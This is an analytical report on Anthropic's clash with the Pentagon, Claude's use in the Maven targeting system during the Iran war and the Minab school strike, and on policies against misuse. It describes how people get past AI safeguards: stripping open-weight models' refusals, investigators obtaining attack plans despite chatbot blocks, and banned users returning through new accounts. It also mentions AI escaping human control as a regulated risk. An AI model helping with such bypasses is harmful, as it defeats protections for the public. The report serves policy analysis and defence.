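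A customer could reasonably drop a supplier over such episodes, but they are weak evidence that the supplier would commit sabotage. The government did not always act as if it expected sabotage. Its lawyers told Lin's court that a contractor could use Claude to write software for a national security system even under the section 3252 designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had started using Anthropic's new Mythos model by April, according to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

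### The case for Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic argues that current models make too many mistakes to attack people without human control. Commercial models' later errors in Vals AI's test make that caution look sensible, although Claude Gov might do better in a system built and tested for military use.

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has all the information needed to judge whether a model is ready. The Pentagon could reasonably argue that it has its own rules for testing autonomous weapons and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude. But a developer knows more about how its models fail, including failures that appeared in earlier versions or with other customers.

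Unreliability also justifies delaying a use rather than banning it permanently. A restriction that expired once Claude had passed agreed tests would have fitted Anthropic's argument better than an open-ended one. It would also have partly addressed the Pentagon's complaint about a private veto, because the decision would have depended on test results rather than on the company's executives.

The argument about surveillance is that the law has fallen behind. An agency that can lawfully obtain records of people's locations, purchases and internet searches could use the kind of fast analysis seen in Anthropic's account-linking test to study far more people closely than its staff could. An "all lawful uses" clause therefore permits more surveillance each year as models improve, without any vote in Congress.

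The usual remedy for an outdated law is a new one, and several members of Congress have proposed bills on military AI. People who like Anthropic's restrictions might object if a company refused to let its model help defend an ally. Still, a company can decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong while legislators decide. Its restrictions apply only to its own product, and Congress could legislate if it disagreed. They also give Americans only modest protection, because the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers.

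Supporters of the Pentagon accept part of this. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business." He objects to a supplier staying in a critical role while reserving control over lawful military uses. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, which would have ended that problem without a blacklist. The Pentagon told the court that cancelling its own contracts would not have addressed subcontractors' use of Claude. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules appear to cover subcontractors too.

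The blacklisting is therefore much harder to defend than the demand for looser terms. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned that such penalties would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's dangers.

Henderson also said that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Under the majority's reading, even training a model to refuse some requests might count as manipulation. A supplier in that position has a reason to play down its model's weaknesses, which would leave the Pentagon knowing less about a system that soldiers depend on. The pressure isn't absolute, since OpenAI negotiated some restrictions without being punished.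 But its restriction on autonomous weapons depends partly on policies the Pentagon can rewrite.

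## Claude in the US military's targeting system during the Iran war

Anthropic's two exceptions did not bar the Pentagon from using Claude in targeting. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, which included Claude, in the campaign. This is the best-documented use of a general-purpose model in real targeting, although much of the detail comes from anonymous sources.

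### What Maven does

The software company Palantir builds Maven, which puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. When a user selects a possible target, the software compares the time, distance and fuel involved in striking it with different aircraft or other weapons. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program, so Maven covers the whole kill chain.

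Much of the time Maven saves was previously spent on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The quoted assessment does not cover how often either team chose the wrong target.

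American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that, according to Israel's military, the United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" preparing target lists before the war. The first-day figure therefore reflects how quickly American forces could strike targets that planners had largely chosen in advance, and how many aircraft and missiles they had nearby. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* describes Maven and Claude as having been used to "find and prioritize" 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, which could be misread as meaning that all the targets were first identified that day. By 6 April the total struck had reached 13,000, an average of about 340 a day.

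### What Claude did inside Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Accounts of what Claude then did in Maven differ. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that pairing Maven with Claude had sped up the campaign. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI tools helped to generate "points of interest". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents.

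Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) goes further and says Claude did not directly recommend targets. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as helping to coordinate Maven's other programs and making them easier to operate.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a statement that Maven ranked targets doesn't establish that Claude did. If an officer asked Claude for the most important radar sites in a province and another program supplied the ranking, people could reasonably describe Claude's part in several ways. It is fairly well established that Claude helped analysts work through intelligence, but much less certain that it proposed or ranked targets. The Decoder relays a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes, but doesn't make clear whether Claude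 did either.

Named officials have confirmed the general account. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions. The evidence for how much language models contributed is weaker. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the government, said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without explaining how either gain was measured.

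The Pentagon's terms already permitted decision support, so nobody had to bypass or remove Claude's safeguards for this work. Making Claude harder to trick would not have prevented this use, because the Pentagon had no reason to hide its purpose.

Withdrawing the model was also difficult. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that Claude had become too important to remove. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Cutting off the military during a war could endanger soldiers who had come to depend on the model.

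### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The news agency AP (2026) reconstructed the attack from video, satellite images and interviews. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children when the explosions began.

Counts of the dead vary. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Air Force Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. American lawmakers cited reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children, in a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). KEYT, an American broadcaster, cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 adults died.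 Airwars' count deserves the most weight because it is based on identified people, though its researchers had no access to the site and many remains were unrecognisable.

In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The newspaper's sources said, according to Futurism, that Centcom officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, but a wall had separated the two since about 2015.

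An unnamed official told AP that an analyst had identified the site as a school as early as seven years before, but the people preparing targets never learned of this. Wes Bryant, who had worked in the Pentagon's office for preventing civilian harm, said it was well known there that the military's no-strike list of protected sites was out of date. The office's work on updating the list stopped when Hegseth cut the office.

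KEYT reports that Centcom received the investigators' findings in April but had not published them by early July. An official said the delay was needed to examine failures that went back years. President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us." The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation, according to Amnesty International USA.

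PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reported in September that American officials knew within hours that US forces were responsible for the strike. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but AP had already reported that the military almost immediately had evidence the school had been hit.

### Whether AI helped to select the school

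Nobody has publicly shown a link between Claude and the choice of the school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it human error. Albergotti's sources also blame people and say the compound was probably on a list that American analysts had built over decades. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes that Claude was unlikely to have been the main cause, but it relies on the New York Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

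Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the building had been added to "an AI-generated target list". Other accounts of the assessment do not include that detail, and Klare himself calls the role of AI unclear.

Officials have explained how the mistake entered the database better than they have explained why the building was hit on the first day. Analysts may have listed the site years before Claude existed, and Maven may still have given it a high priority in February. In that case, the software would have passed on an old human mistake and perhaps made it more dangerous. Futurism reports that investigators were checking whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, and more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

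The military may not have records showing whether AI was used in a particular strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A Centcom official said at the time that computer vision helped to identify targets for that night's attacks on more than 85 sites. Asked about al-Rawi two years later, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether his death resulted from one of those strikes. The Minab investigation is much larger and may have found more, but the lack of a proven link is only weak evidence that AI played no part.

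### Amodei's statement

Dario Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know what role Claude had played, because it could not see how the military used its models. In Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, he called the strike "a really terrible thing" but said that this kind of use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human makes the final decision. He thought the strike showed why that principle was so important.

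The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) argues that Amodei could not know whether the principle had been obeyed if he did not know how the military had used the model. He could not know this directly, but he could infer that it had been obeyed from Pentagon policy, which requires humans to select all targets, and from Cooper's public assurance. Anthropic would then be relying on its customer's word.

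Amodei's use of the strike as an illustration is less convincing. According to officials, people compiled the list, failed to correct it and approved the attack. On that account, the strike killed the children without crossing Anthropic's red line. The case is therefore better evidence that a human decision is not enough to protect civilians than that it does protect them, although an autonomous system using the same database could have made the same mistake with even less chance of anyone catching it.

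Emily Chang, the interviewer, pointed out that the school had a website and asked whether Claude should have spotted it. Amodei returned to the principle of human control in his answer. It is not known whether anyone asked Claude to check the site or whether the classified system could search public pages, so it is unclear whether Claude could have found the website.

### Human approval when the list is long

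Several groups of people normally help choose and approve US military targets. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that must not be attacked. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners write the orders. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that approval usually comes from a three-star commander. Albergotti reports that reviewers would also have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

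The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for two days on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have about 29 minutes per target. With 2,000 reviewers, each target would get 48 hours of work. The number of people who reviewed the Iranian list is not public, but an army that treated Maven's staff savings as a reason to employ fewer reviewers could lose many hours of checking per target.

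Half an hour is long enough to search for a school's website, so lack of time may not be the whole explanation. The reviewers also needed a reason to look. If they checked the target against the database that contained the mistake, it would have appeared correct. A second reviewer adds little protection unless they consult a new source, such as a recent image or a public directory. Albergotti similarly argues that a reviewer who did not compare new satellite pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

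Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe much weaker human review. Israel used the Gospel, a system that generated targets, and Lavender, which at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars claimed to spend 20 seconds on each target and to add nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. One unnamed source's account doesn't show that every Israeli officer worked this way. Lavender identified individuals, while the Minab compound was a fixed site that planners could study for years. There is no evidence that American officers approved targets in 20 seconds.

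Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said that commanders could use the time that faster software saves to think more carefully. He worried that ambitious officers would use it to make more decisions instead, and asked, "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" CSIS is more confident and says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor" because users can check the AI's labels in the same program. This makes checking easier, but it does not show that people under pressure do it.

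### Whether better analysis could reduce civilian harm

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. A program could have detected the wall and the separate entrance by comparing old and new satellite images. A simple internet search would also have turned up the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

The argument about searching is strong, because a model could easily check every entry on a long target list against public records, and a false alarm would only make an analyst look again. The argument about images is weaker, because Claude Opus 5.5 marked this school as a target in most of Vals AI's later trials. Purpose-built computer vision might do better, but *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (Brennan Center, 2026) reports that in 2024 Maven's programs correctly identified a tank only about 60% of the time in good weather and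 30% in snow. They have probably improved since.

The American military already had Maven, computer vision and Claude in February, and the school was still hit. Albergotti explains that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets and relied on older human work for fixed ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of the Minab images. AI could probably have helped protect the school, but only if someone had used it for that purpose. The software that speeds up the search for targets could also keep the no-strike list up to date, work the Pentagon had cut.

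Greater accuracy also might not reduce deaths. An army that strikes 100 targets with a 2% error rate makes two mistakes. If AI halves that rate but lets the army strike 1,000 targets, the army makes ten. Supporters could fairly reply that a faster campaign might end a war sooner, or that commanders would have struck the extra targets anyway with worse information. Amodei makes the related argument that stronger American forces deter wars.

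There is little evidence to settle this, because nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American military assessments of civilian harm and found that the military had not examined the technology used to choose targets. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but car companies can count miles and crashes.

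## Duties for developers and model hosts to prevent misuse

The Pentagon's contract allowed it to use Claude in the Iran war, so stronger guardrails for ordinary customers would not have affected that campaign. Individuals, armed groups and foreign weapons programmes, which have no such contract, bypass guardrails, run open-weight models, or make requests that no guardrail covers. Most proposed remedies work against only one or two of these methods.

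| Measure | Who would act | Missing guardrail it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for weapons and targeting | Developers of closed models, hosting companies | Never built, and some bypasses |
| Identity checks | Developers, companies that resell access | Bypassed |
| Sharing findings | Developers, with legal protection from governments | Bypassed |
| Warning the police | Developers and hosting companies | Bypassed or never built |
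| Removal tests before release | Open-weight developers or government testers | Stripped |
| Staged or withheld release | Open-weight developers | Stripped |
| Filtered training data | Developers | Stripped, and some bypasses |
| Duties for repositories and hosts | Sites that distribute models, companies that run them | Stripped |

None of these measures restores a guardrail that a developer has relaxed by agreement, because the developer has then chosen to allow the use.

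### Classifiers and the cost of false alarms

Developers of closed models could extend the classifiers they use against chemical and biological weapons to conventional weapons and targeting. They would be starting from almost nothing, since no classifier blocked a request in Vals AI's test of 14 models. Anthropic argues that introducing an imperfect weapons classifier and improving it is better than leaving the risk alone. That is reasonable if the early mistakes do little harm, which depends heavily on how rare malicious requests are.

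Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 95 malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct. This happens even though the classifier labels 99% of requests correctly, because innocent requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

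Whether this false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on what the company does with flagged requests. If it refuses them, one innocent request in a hundred fails, which would inconvenience a surveyor and could endanger somebody waiting for a rescue team. If staff instead review each flag for two minutes, and the 10 million requests are one day's traffic, the company needs about 420 reviewers. Sending every flag to the police would be useless.

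A more precise classifier would help a great deal. Anthropic's best system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At a false-alarm rate that low, the service in the example would wrongly flag about 5,000 requests, and one flag in 54 would be correct. Targeting requests are much harder to tell from ordinary ones, so a targeting classifier would probably do worse.

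The company could also run a second check on the flagged requests. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, which five reviewers could handle. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a question about stabilising a crop-spraying drone may look suspicious to both checks.

These figures support starting with a narrow classifier. It could block overt requests to mark military targets in what looks like live footage and send ambiguous engineering questions to account-level review, but it would miss careful users. GAO's investigators triggered safeguards on all four chatbots and still got their plans, so a classifier is better at making an attack harder than at preventing it.

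### Identity checks and wider access for verified users

A developer could refuse sensitive requests from anonymous users and allow more of them from people whose identity and employer it has checked. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its models' most advanced biological abilities. This approach relaxes a guardrail for some customers so that the developer can keep a stricter one for everyone else.

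Exempting verified users would also reduce the false alarms. If they sent 90% of the innocent requests flagged in the example, false alarms would fall from about 100,000 to about 10,000. Drone engineers and war crimes investigators would benefit most.

Determined users have evaded access restrictions. The Russian drone team disguised its location and held nine accounts, and the operator of the covert virology platform regained access to Claude within days of a ban. A document check would have made both harder, but people can borrow, buy or forge documents. An engineer at a missile institute may also have excellent credentials, and would pass any test of expertise more easily than a student building a drone for a competition.

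Most of the burden of identity checks would fall on honest users. Some have no accepted document, and a dissident may have good reason not to give one to a company. A volunteer defence unit might fail a check that an established arms manufacturer passes. Developers could limit these harms by asking for identification only for a few tasks, such as writing guidance software. Checking everyone who uploads a photograph would be disproportionate, so identity checks are better suited to preventing misuse for weapons engineering than for locating people.

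### Sharing findings between companies

A ban by one company does little to stop a user who has accounts with five others, as Boko Haram did. Companies could tell each other which accounts they have closed, what methods the users tried and what warning signs staff noticed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share some information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

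Competitors that exchange information about customers risk breaking competition law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created a shield from antitrust liability for American companies that share information about cyber threats. A warning about somebody designing a rocket would probably fall outside that protection unless hacking was also involved. Extending the shield to information about weapons and attack planning would impose little burden, and sharing would remain voluntary.

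Social media companies already help each other find terrorist videos by sharing digital fingerprints of the files. This works because people repost the same video. A weapons project produces no repeated file to match, and its members can word each request differently, so AI developers and model hosts would have to share descriptions of behaviour, which are vaguer than fingerprints.

Sharing names would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans an engineer, they can use a competitor's model, but a shared blacklist could shut them out of every leading model. Companies should therefore share methods freely, but share names only when the evidence is strong and the person can appeal. Even a scheme with extensive sharing would have gaps, because a company gains little by publicising its own failures and Chinese developers are unlikely to take part.

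### When a company should warn the police

OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge shooter before the attack, which made a legal duty to report dangerous users look attractive. American law generally lets a company disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but does not require disclosure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot's operator counts as a hosting service under the Act when the conversations are private.

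California's rule for psychotherapists is a useful model. Since the 1970s, its courts have held that a therapist may have to act when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable victim. AI companies could have a similar duty once an employee has read the conversation and found a specific and credible threat. Suppose reviewers in the earlier example received the 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, and passed on 80 of the true alarms and 50 of the false ones. The police would get 130 reports, more than half of them correct. Without human review, they would get about 1,090 reports, about one in twelve of them correct.

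The penalties for failing to report would need careful design. If a law punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting innocent people, they would protect themselves by reporting almost everything. A duty to report might also discourage companies from looking for threats, because a company that keeps no records has nothing to report. Some companies already keep no records for certain business customers.

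A duty to report misuse to local police suits cases involving lone attackers in countries with dependable police. It does little about foreign weapons programmes, because local police cannot visit a workshop in Yemen. Intelligence agencies are better recipients for those reports. Under a repressive government, the same duty could expose protesters to the security service.

### Testing whether safeguards survive before release

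A developer cannot correct an open-weight model after publishing it, so any testing has to happen beforehand. The developer or an outside tester would try to remove the model's refusals and retrain it on harmful material, then measure what the altered version can do.

Testing whether users can remove an open-weight model's refusals has a predictable result. The Financial Times removed Llama 3.3's guardrails in less than ten minutes, and no defence has reliably survived determined retraining. A rule that banned any model whose refusals a user could remove would therefore ban nearly all open-weight models, including small ones that pose little danger. Testing what a model can do once its refusals are removed is more informative, because the danger depends on those remaining abilities.

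Such tests cost little compared with training a leading model, though a small developer might struggle to pay for weapons experts. The lack of agreed methods is a bigger obstacle. Public tests of targeting are very new, and there is no agreement on how accurately a model must work out where a photograph was taken before releasing it becomes unacceptable.

Testers also have to choose what to compare a new model with. A model that locates photographs about as well as Kimi K3 gives attackers little they could not already download, so its developer could fairly argue that publishing it adds almost no risk. But if regulators always accepted that argument, the least careful developer would set the standard for all the others. Each small improvement would also look harmless next to the previous one. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what a competent analyst can do with a search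 engine, would avoid this.

A test before release shows only what a model can do at the time. Users may later connect the model to better search tools or find a more effective way of retraining it. A cautious developer would leave a margin for such improvements but could not know how large to make it.

### Staged release, withheld release and filtered data

The think tank CFG proposes that developers open a model in stages as evidence of its safety grows, rather than simply choosing between open and closed. A developer might first offer a monitored service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and finally publish them.

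Moonshot AI already did something like this with Kimi K3, perhaps for commercial reasons. It offered the model as a service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The British and American governments' assessment of its cyber skills came out on 23 July, so outsiders examined the model before the weights were public. But eleven days is very little time, and they tested the version Moonshot was running, with its safeguards intact.

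Delaying the release of a model's weights is more useful against cyberattacks than against targeting. If testers find that a model can break into common software, engineers can repair the software before the release. There is no equivalent repair for a photograph that someone posted years ago. A few months' notice would let armed forces and journalists change some habits, but most people would never hear about it.

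Withholding a model altogether works only if other developers also hold back. CFG points out that Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and flagged a potentially high risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution may achieve little, although those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge and so don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. Safety practices also vary widely between companies. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in 2025 for more safety work, while Meta released Llama 4 without publicly assessing it against the company's own safety framework.

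Withholding a model also deprives hospitals, researchers and smaller countries of the benefits described earlier. That loss seems hard to justify when other downloadable models already provide the same targeting help, but more reasonable for a model that could guide weapons far better than anything public.

Filtering the training data is cheaper and still lets the developer publish the model. It is unlikely to work for targeting, but it might work for detailed explosives instructions, which, like dangerous biology, come from a limited body of text. A law requiring developers to filter out material on conventional weapons in general would probably make models worse at history, journalism and civil engineering.

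### Duties for repositories and hosting companies

Repositories such as Hugging Face and companies that host models stand between an open-weight developer and most users.

A law could require repositories to remove models advertised as stripped of their guardrails. This would make them harder for a casual user to find, but others have copied many of these models, and an uploader could stop advertising them that way. A repository could instead test whether the models it distributes answer harmful requests. CFG counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025, so putting 100 requests to each would take more than 20 million answers. A large company could afford that, but a volunteer project perhaps could not. The test would also flag many base models, which developers publish before any refusal training and which researchers use for legitimate work. Repositories could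 put such models behind an identity check instead of deleting them.

Duties on hosting companies are more promising because these companies can see requests and close accounts. They could run classifiers, keep records for a limited time and check customers who make heavy use of models with their guardrails removed. Hosts have the most control over use of the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which most people could use only through a host.

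Security researchers who use models without guardrails to test defences would lose some privacy and convenience. The duty could fail completely if a host moved to a country that ignored it, and an army or intelligence service could run models on its own computers without a host. Even so, a host that wants customers in a large market usually needs payment processing and a legal presence there, which gives regulators some hold over it.

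### American law in December 2026

No US federal law sets safety requirements specifically for the most capable general-purpose models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up federal reviews of new models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. The order told agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was excellent at targeting but mediocre at hacking could therefore be left out. Separate agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office, also cover biological and chemical risks.

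The administration has since secured promises from companies. In August, lawmakers were calling its approach ad hoc (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is not legally binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The deadlines are 31 December for hiring the auditors and January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

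Auditors can check whether a company keeps its promises. But a company that has promised nothing about marking targets in images could pass its audit and still help anyone who asks to mark them.

Congress has three main proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

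The FRONTIER Act would give companies the most freedom, and its revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. The original bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), that version counted a risk as catastrophic only if a model would contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also had to involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping human control.

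GAO's four attack plans show how much this definition leaves out. Two involved vehicle bombs, which can kill more than 50 people but are conventional weapons. The other two involved attacking the electrical grid with a drone or firearms, neither of which is a cyber weapon. A person would have carried out each attack, so the clause on unsupervised conduct would not apply either. The definition also excluded publicly accessible information, and GAO said the information was not new. An autonomous weapon that used a leading model to kill 50 people without human oversight might qualify, unless it was part of lawful federal activity.

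A House amendment from June had somewhat broader wording that included serious disruption of critical infrastructure as an AI security risk, whatever weapon caused it (House Rules Committee, 2026). This could cover an attack on the power grid but not an attack on a crowd.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, following checks by independent organisations. For open-weight models, the most useful time to intervene is before release. Any effect on weapons targeting would depend on what the regulator chose to test.

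The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It is the only one of the three with formal Republican support. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A regulator could read those terms to cover conventional weapons, but the announcement does not mention such weapons.

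The draft's liability rule is poorly suited to misuse. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But a model that marks a soldier as a target at its user's request has done what the user intended. Courts might still consider the developer's intentions, in which case the rule would cover more cases.

Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, probably long after open-weight models had overtaken today's closed models. The government's ability to test models is another limit. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on an earlier proposal, argues that a release requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with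 new models.

State laws do not fill the gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft with laws in California and New York and finds largely similar definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. Ordinary criminal law covers attack planning, but it mainly punishes the attacker.

### European and Chinese rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, summarise the training data and respect copyright. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements.

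That exemption ends if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if it publishes the weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public safety, so the Commission could apply it to attack planning. In practice, companies follow a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The code requires them always to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Conventional weapons are not on this list, though companies are also supposed to look for other risks. The code calls for safeguards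 that can withstand hostile retraining, taking account of how the developer releases the model, which comes close to requiring a test of whether they can be removed. Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, refused to sign the code.

Size thresholds leave many stripped models outside these duties. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model like Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, needs around 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. This is below the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but it is unlikely to do so for thousands of them. People who strip models are also mostly outside the rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the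 computing power used to train the original, and stripping takes a tiny fraction of that.

China regulates public services more than downloadable files. Its 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit content that promotes terrorism or violence or endangers national security. A provider that finds users breaking the law must restrict them, keep records and report them to the authorities. These rules are broad enough to cover help with an ordinary bomb, and they impose a reporting duty that Western countries are still debating. But they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not govern what someone in Nigeria does with a Chinese model on a private computer. They are also part of a censorship system, which makes them a poor template for a democracy.

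A separate, non-binding Chinese safety framework, first published in 2024, warns that AI could help non-experts obtain missiles as well as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Few of these documents mention conventional weapons.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover conventional weapons and attack planning? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June | In force, reviews voluntary | No, mainly cyber |
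| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee, since revised | Not help to a human attacker |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Depends on what the regulator tests |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Depends on the standards set |
| EU AI Act | In force | Possible, but the code does not name them |
| China's 2023 measures | In force | Yes, for public services in mainland China |

Extending the Western rules would require fairly little drafting. Legislators could add conventional explosives, weapons guidance and the targeting of people to the risks that developers must assess, and leave the rest of each system unchanged. They would also have to lower or drop the 50-casualty threshold to cover most shootings and many bombings. A lower threshold would produce many more reports about events in which a chatbot played a trivial part.

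### Borders and small developers

A national law cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, and in 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China. If only American companies had to withhold theirs, users could download Kimi K3 instead. This is a strong objection to one country imposing strict release rules alone. It is a weaker objection to duties on hosts, which can apply to any model a company runs or sells within the country, wherever the model came from. Rules on closed models also remain somewhat useful while those models are better than open ones, especially at guiding weapons.

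An agreement between the United States and China would achieve more. Both governments have reason to fear terrorists with better weapons, but each also wants its own forces to have the technology. They might agree to test whether models help people make bombs well before they agreed on anything about targeting.

Small developers have a different objection, which is cost. A $1 million review is a trivial expense for a company spending $10 billion on AI, but it would take half the budget of a university group with $2 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this with tiers. Only companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need annual audits, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan puts the threshold for continuous outside assessment at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The tiers protect small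 developers, but they could also exempt inexpensive models that are good at finding people in photographs.

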